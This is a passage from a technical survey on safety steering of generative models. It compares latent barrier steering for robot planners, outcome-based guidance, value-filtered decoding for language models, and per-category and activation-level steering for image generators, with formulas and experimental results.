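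Steering the noise one chunk at a time also gives an engineer no simple way to select a route, because the policy draws new noise for every chunk and "go round on the right" depends on many separate draws. In *Behavioral Mode Discovery for Fine-tuning Multimodal Generative Policies*, Longhini, Emukpere and colleagues (2026) train a second policy that chooses the noise based on the robot's current state and a code that stays fixed for the whole run. Another network is trained to predict the code from the states the robot visits, and the second policy earns a reward when the prediction is correct. As a result, different codes produce recognisably different behaviours, while the original policy stays unchanged.

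This method could add a route selector to an existing policy, but it would need many practice runs. Longhini and colleagues use it to preserve a policy's variety during fine-tuning, not to avoid hazards.

### Latent Barrier Steering

In *Latent Barrier Steering*, Zhang and colleagues build the route selector into the planner during training. An encoder compresses each demonstrated path into a behaviour latent z of two or four numbers, and a flow model learns to generate the path from z. An extra loss makes the distance between two latents proportional to the distance between their paths, allowing for differences in timing. Nearby latents should then give similar paths, and a large change in z should change the route.

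With the sampling noise held fixed, each latent gives one path with waypoints τ⁰(z) to τᴴ(z). Let b be the safety margin at a point and δ a required buffer. The latent margin is

m(z) = −(1/β) · log Σₖ exp(−β · (b(τᵏ(z)) − δ)).

The latent margin is a smooth version of the smallest buffered margin along the path. It never exceeds the true minimum and falls below it by at most log(H + 1) / β. With the paper's setting of β = 10 and a path of 51 waypoints, the gap can reach 0.39, so a path can have a negative latent margin and still be safe.

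The latent then moves in the direction

u = u₀ + μ · ∇m, with μ = max((−κ · sgn(m) · |m|ᵖ − u₀ · ∇m) / ‖∇m‖², 0),

where u₀ is a slight pull toward the centre of the latent space, and κ and p set the required rate of improvement. This is the barrier formula from *SafeDiffuser* with a different rate, but it changes two or four numbers instead of every waypoint. With their settings of κ = 1 and p = 0.5, a latent margin of −0.25 has to rise at a rate of at least 0.5. The planner takes up to 20 steps of size 0.1, stops early if the margin reaches zero, and keeps each coordinate of z between −6 and 6.

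Finally, the planner generates the path for the new latent, and a barrier-based corrector moves any waypoints that are still unsafe. The corrector works like SafeFlowMatcher's, but it starts from a path that needs less repair.

### The recovery theorem

Zhang and colleagues prove that the latent margin reaches zero within a time of

|m₀|¹⁻ᵖ / (κ · (1 − p)),

where m₀ is the starting margin, and does not become negative again. This is SafeFlowMatcher's recovery bound, with the shortfall V = −m in place of a waypoint's violation. The theorem assumes that the latent stays inside the permitted region and that, wherever the margin is negative, its gradient is longer than some fixed positive value.

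In effect, these assumptions require that some latent in the region gives a safe path. If none did, the margin's maximum over the region would be below zero. Either the gradient would be zero at that maximum, or the maximum would be on the edge of the region and the search would push against the edge. Training encourages a well-behaved latent space but does not guarantee one.

At the median starting margins in the experiments, the bound corresponds to about 20 steps for planar navigation, 9 for a robot arm and 16 for a maze. The search had 20 steps, yet the margin was still negative in 84% to 90% of episodes. The theorem applies to continuous movement with exact gradients, while the search takes finite steps along estimated gradients. In the navigation task, the search also reached the edge of the permitted region in every episode. Another theorem, which allows for finite steps and gradient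 errors, guarantees only that the margin gets close to zero.

The search is still useful if it ends with the latent margin below zero. In the paper's analysis, the bound on the corrector's total effort grows with V to the power 1.5. In navigation, the search raised the median latent margin from −1.03 to −0.08, which would lower that bound by a factor of about 46. The measured effort fell less, by a factor of 4.5, from 1.37 to 0.30.

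### What latent steering adds to path repair

Zhang and colleagues tested three hazard layouts in each domain. The first leaves a demonstrated route open, the second blocks all the demonstrated routes but leaves a gap between them, and the third requires both a change of route and local repair. The table gives the percentage of episodes that reached the goal with path repair alone and with latent steering followed by path repair.

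| Layout | Navigation: repair alone | Navigation: latent first | Arm: repair alone | Arm: latent first | Maze: repair alone | Maze: latent first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One route open | 18 | 100 | 14 | 100 | 0 | 95 |
| Gap between routes | 22 | 90 | 0 | 100 | 18 | 90 |
| Route change and repair | 4 | 82 | 0 | 98 | 53 | 93 |

Every path was safe except 2% of the paths with repair alone in one maze layout. SafeFlowMatcher did well in its own maze tests, so the low figures for repair alone probably reflect hazards that block a whole route. Each layout is a single scene with a fixed start and goal, and its 50 or 60 episodes differ only in their sampling noise. The safety figures exclude the maze's walls. For the arm, they cover only the gripper's planned path, not collisions involving the rest of the arm or errors in following the plan.

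Neither stage was enough alone. In the third layout, latent steering without repair reached the goal in 95% to 100% of episodes but was safe in only 10% to 20%. When plain gradient ascent on the latent margin replaced the barrier update, and repair followed, the policy reached the goal in 76% of navigation episodes, 92% of arm episodes and 68% of maze episodes. Most of the benefit therefore came from steering the latent by either rule, although the barrier rule added 25 percentage points in the maze. Zhang and colleagues explain that plain ascent keeps pushing toward more cautious paths even when the margin is already improving fast enough.

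Choosing the safest of 64 random latents and then repairing its path worked much worse. This method never reached the goal in navigation or the maze, and reached it in 36% of arm episodes. The safest path may be one that stays away from both the hazard and the goal. The comparison is not quite even, because the random latents came from the whole latent space, while the other searches started from a latent that the encoder supplied.

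The layout with a gap between routes needs a path nobody demonstrated, and the planner usually found one by moving to a latent between the known routes. This helps if the space between them is free, but the same move could send the robot into a pillar that the demonstrators avoided and the margin function leaves out. The paper does not measure how plausible the steered paths are, but on the arm their curvature was two to four times that of the unsteered planner's paths.

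Each latent step requires five or nine complete plans, because the method estimates the gradient by changing one latent coordinate at a time. The search ran once, before the robot moved, and took between 0.35 and 4.5 seconds. The planner does not need retraining for a new hazard, but it must already have learned a behaviour latent.

### Steering only some sampling steps

The latent fixes the route before sampling begins. A method that steers during sampling has to act before the sample commits to a mode if it is to change the route. Mishra and Manchester (2026), in *Training-Free Imitation Learning with Closed-Form Diffusion Policies*, guide the earlier denoising steps and leave the last few to the policy. Their guidance comes from labelled demonstrations instead of a safety reward. For a finite set of demonstrations, a formula gives the score at any noise level σ without a trained network:

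score = (k(a) − a) / σ²,

where k(a) is a weighted average of the demonstrated actions, scaled to the current noise level, in which those nearest to a count most. If someone labels the demonstrations that show the wanted behaviour, such as approaching from the right, the guidance is

w · (k_wanted(a) − k_all(a)) / σ².

Near a wanted demonstration, the two averages agree and the guidance shrinks. If the policy has no mode there, its own score keeps the sample elsewhere, so the averages stay apart and dividing their difference by σ² makes the guidance very large as σ falls. If the averages differ by 1 and w is 1, the guidance grows from 100 at σ = 0.1 to 10,000 at σ = 0.01. Mishra and Manchester therefore omit the guidance near the end of sampling. If the policy has a suitable mode, early guidance only has to bring the sample close enough for the policy to move it the rest of the way.

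In a test on Push-T, the policy was guided to move clockwise near the end of the task. It scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 without guidance and 0.79 for a policy built from the labelled demonstrations alone.

Other methods steer at the end of sampling. *PACT* uses its safety gradient only at the lowest noise levels, and Jia and How steer their delivery robot after the last sampling step. When to steer depends on where the gradient comes from. A collision cost needs a good estimate of the finished action, which is available only late. The formula for labelled demonstrations applies directly to noisy actions, so it can steer before the route is settled, but it requires suitable demonstrations that someone has labelled.

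### Steering at the moments that matter

*PPGuide* (Wang, Jha and colleagues, 2026) learns which moments of a task decide its outcome, using only a record of whether each attempt succeeded. A network predicts the outcome of an attempt from all its action chunks and learns how much weight to give each one. The method labels chunks with unusually high weight "success-relevant" or "failure-relevant", depending on the attempt's outcome. It labels the remaining chunks, more than ten times as many, "irrelevant".

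A smaller classifier then learns to predict these labels from a single chunk and observation. Its gradients steer the sampler weakly toward success-relevant actions and more strongly away from failure-relevant ones. Wang and colleagues keep the steering toward success weak because a successful action, such as the final grasp, is right only at one moment, and constantly steering toward it can destabilise the rest of the movement.

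The sampler still applies guidance at moments labeled "irrelevant" because it follows the gradients of the log-probabilities of the other two labels, and those gradients can be large even when the probabilities are small. An engineer would have to add a threshold to leave unimportant moments unguided.

*PPGuide* also applies its guidance only at alternate denoising steps to save computation. Across eight simulated tasks and two versions of the policy, success averaged 48.0% without guidance, 53.3% with guidance at alternate steps and 53.8% with guidance at every step. Halving the number of guided steps therefore lowered average success by only 0.5 percentage points. These tests measured task success, not safety, and did not show whether the schedule reduces conflict. The method also learns from the policy's attempts, so its labels are poor when the policy rarely succeeds.

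Selective intervention is easier to see in language models, because they generate a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) defines V as the probability that the finished response will be safe if the unsteered model continues from the current point. The method excludes every token that would bring V below a threshold c and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest. A common alternative multiplies each token's probability by exp(λ · V), which is the tilted distribution applied to one token. This changes the probabilities whenever V differs between tokens, even if every token keeps V above c.

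The threshold limits how often the filter interferes with responses that would have been safe anyway. If the model answers a prompt safely with probability p, the chance that V falls below c at any point in a safe response is at most

c / (1 − c) · (1 − p) / p.

With p = 0.9, this is 11% for c = 0.5 and 1.2% for c = 0.1. The proof uses the ratio (1 − V) / V in responses that end up safe. The ratio's expected value at the next token equals its current value, and a positive quantity with that property rarely rises far above its starting point.

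The bound requires the true value of V, but in practice a small classifier estimates V from the model's internal activations. Einbinder and colleagues use a sample of safe responses to set the threshold so that the filter intervenes needlessly at a chosen rate. On three sets of prompts, the filter raised the share of harmless responses from 84% to 93.5%, from 76% to 93.5% and from 86% to 92.5%. Reweighting the tokens with the same estimates reached 90.5%, 79.5% and 88.5%, but those results used the weakest of the five strengths in the paper's main comparison.

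At these settings, the filter was not very selective. The target rates of needless intervention on safe responses were 45%, 85% and 65%, although an intervention may start by replacing a single token. The same language model labelled the training data and judged the results, so the classifier may have learned some of that model's errors.

### Applying one safety direction at a time

When several safety requirements apply, steering for all of them can weaken the one that matters. Xiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) show this in *When Safety Collides* using Safe Latent Diffusion, which steers an image generator away from seven kinds of harmful content by treating all their keywords as one concept. The table gives the percentage of harmful images for two kinds of prompt.

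| Steering away from | Sexual prompts | Violent prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2 | 52.8 |
| Sexual content | 3.2 | 26.4 |
| Violence | 59.4 | 6.2 |
| Hate | 72.4 | 34.6 |
| All seven kinds | 48.8 | 13.6 |

Steering away from all categories at once did much worse than steering away from only the category that matched the prompt, because the separate directions partly cancelled. Steering sexual prompts away from hate did slightly worse than no steering.

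Their method, CASG, selects one harm category at every denoising step. It computes the direction in which each category's keywords would move the image, compares it with the direction of the user's prompt, and steers away only from the category with the highest cosine similarity. This removes interference between the safety directions, but the steering still opposes the generator, which is currently moving toward the selected harm.

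CASG reduced the share of harmful images by 15.4 percentage points, from 25.2% to 9.8%, on the benchmark where it helped most. On three others the share fell by 2.5 to 5.9 points, and image quality hardly changed. When GPT-4o instead chose one category based on the prompt before generation, the share on the first benchmark was 12.3%, so most of the gain there came from using a single category. But on another benchmark, GPT-4o's fixed choice produced 20.1% harmful images, compared with 15.7% for the combined concept and 9.8% for CASG. CASG needs a separate network prediction for each category at every step.

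Selecting one direction is riskier when several requirements matter at once. In Zheng and colleagues' driving scene, the collision penalty alone made the car leave the road, and only the two penalties together kept it safe. An image with two harms raises the same difficulty, although CASG can switch between them from step to step.

### Steering selected layers

During training, a separate network can keep safety updates away from the weights that learned to imitate. At run time, an engineer can instead alter the activations of selected layers, which are the intermediate values that the network computes. Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) do this for image generators with a method called Conditioned Activation Transport. At each selected layer, it replaces the activation z at every position with

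z′ = z + α · C(z̄) · (T(z̄) − z̄),

where z̄ is the average activation over all positions and α sets the strength. T is a small network that learns to turn the activations of an unsafe prompt into those of a similar safe one. C is a gate, equal to 1 when the activation looks unsafe and 0 otherwise, so an activation that looks safe passes through unchanged.

One version of the gate uses an ellipsoid fitted around the activations of known unsafe prompts, large enough to contain about 95% of them. The gate opens when a new activation falls inside the ellipsoid. Each layer has its own gate because harmful content may become recognisable only deep in the network, so a single early check could miss it.

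The method needs pairs of training examples that differ in safety and little else. Chrabąszcz and colleagues generated about 2,300 pairs of prompts, such as one about growing lettuce indoors and one about growing marijuana in a hidden room. T also learns to leave the safe prompt in each pair unchanged, which gives some protection if the gate opens by mistake.

They report that the method reduced harmful images while preserving image quality on two generators with different architectures. Simpler methods that apply a linear change to every prompt often damaged harmless images. In a two-dimensional test, the safe and unsafe examples formed ovals at right angles to each other with the same average, so shifting by the difference between the averages did nothing. The learned network matched the safe oval.

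### When the policy has no safe alternative

Suppose boxes now block every route to the mug. Latent Barrier Steering passes the best path it found to the corrector, which can still keep the gripper's planned path clear of the boxes, though the path may stop short of the mug. The planner also raises a flag when the final latent margin is negative. This flag does not reliably predict failure, because the margin was negative in at least 84% of episodes in the third layout, and most of those episodes still ended safely at the goal.

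INSPO's search may find no safe candidate, which leaves its selection rule with nothing to choose from. Chen and colleagues write that such cases need a separate fail-safe. A network trained to shift the noise does not even detect this failure, because it outputs a shift whether or not the resulting action is safe.

Leaving the last sampling steps to the policy has a more direct drawback. If early guidance has not brought the sample near a suitable mode, the policy completes one of its usual movements, and the arm heads for a box. Value-filtered decoding samples a limited number of candidate tokens and, if all of them fall below the threshold, takes the one with the highest estimated value. The response continues, but V is no longer guaranteed to stay above the threshold. In Conditioned Activation Transport, harmful content unlike the training examples can fall outside the ellipsoid, so the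 gate stays closed and the image is not steered.

For the arm, an engineer can add a collision check on the finished action and stop the arm if the check fails. The check should cover the whole arm and the motion the controller will produce, because INSPO and Latent Barrier Steering can accept a planned path that the robot does not follow exactly.
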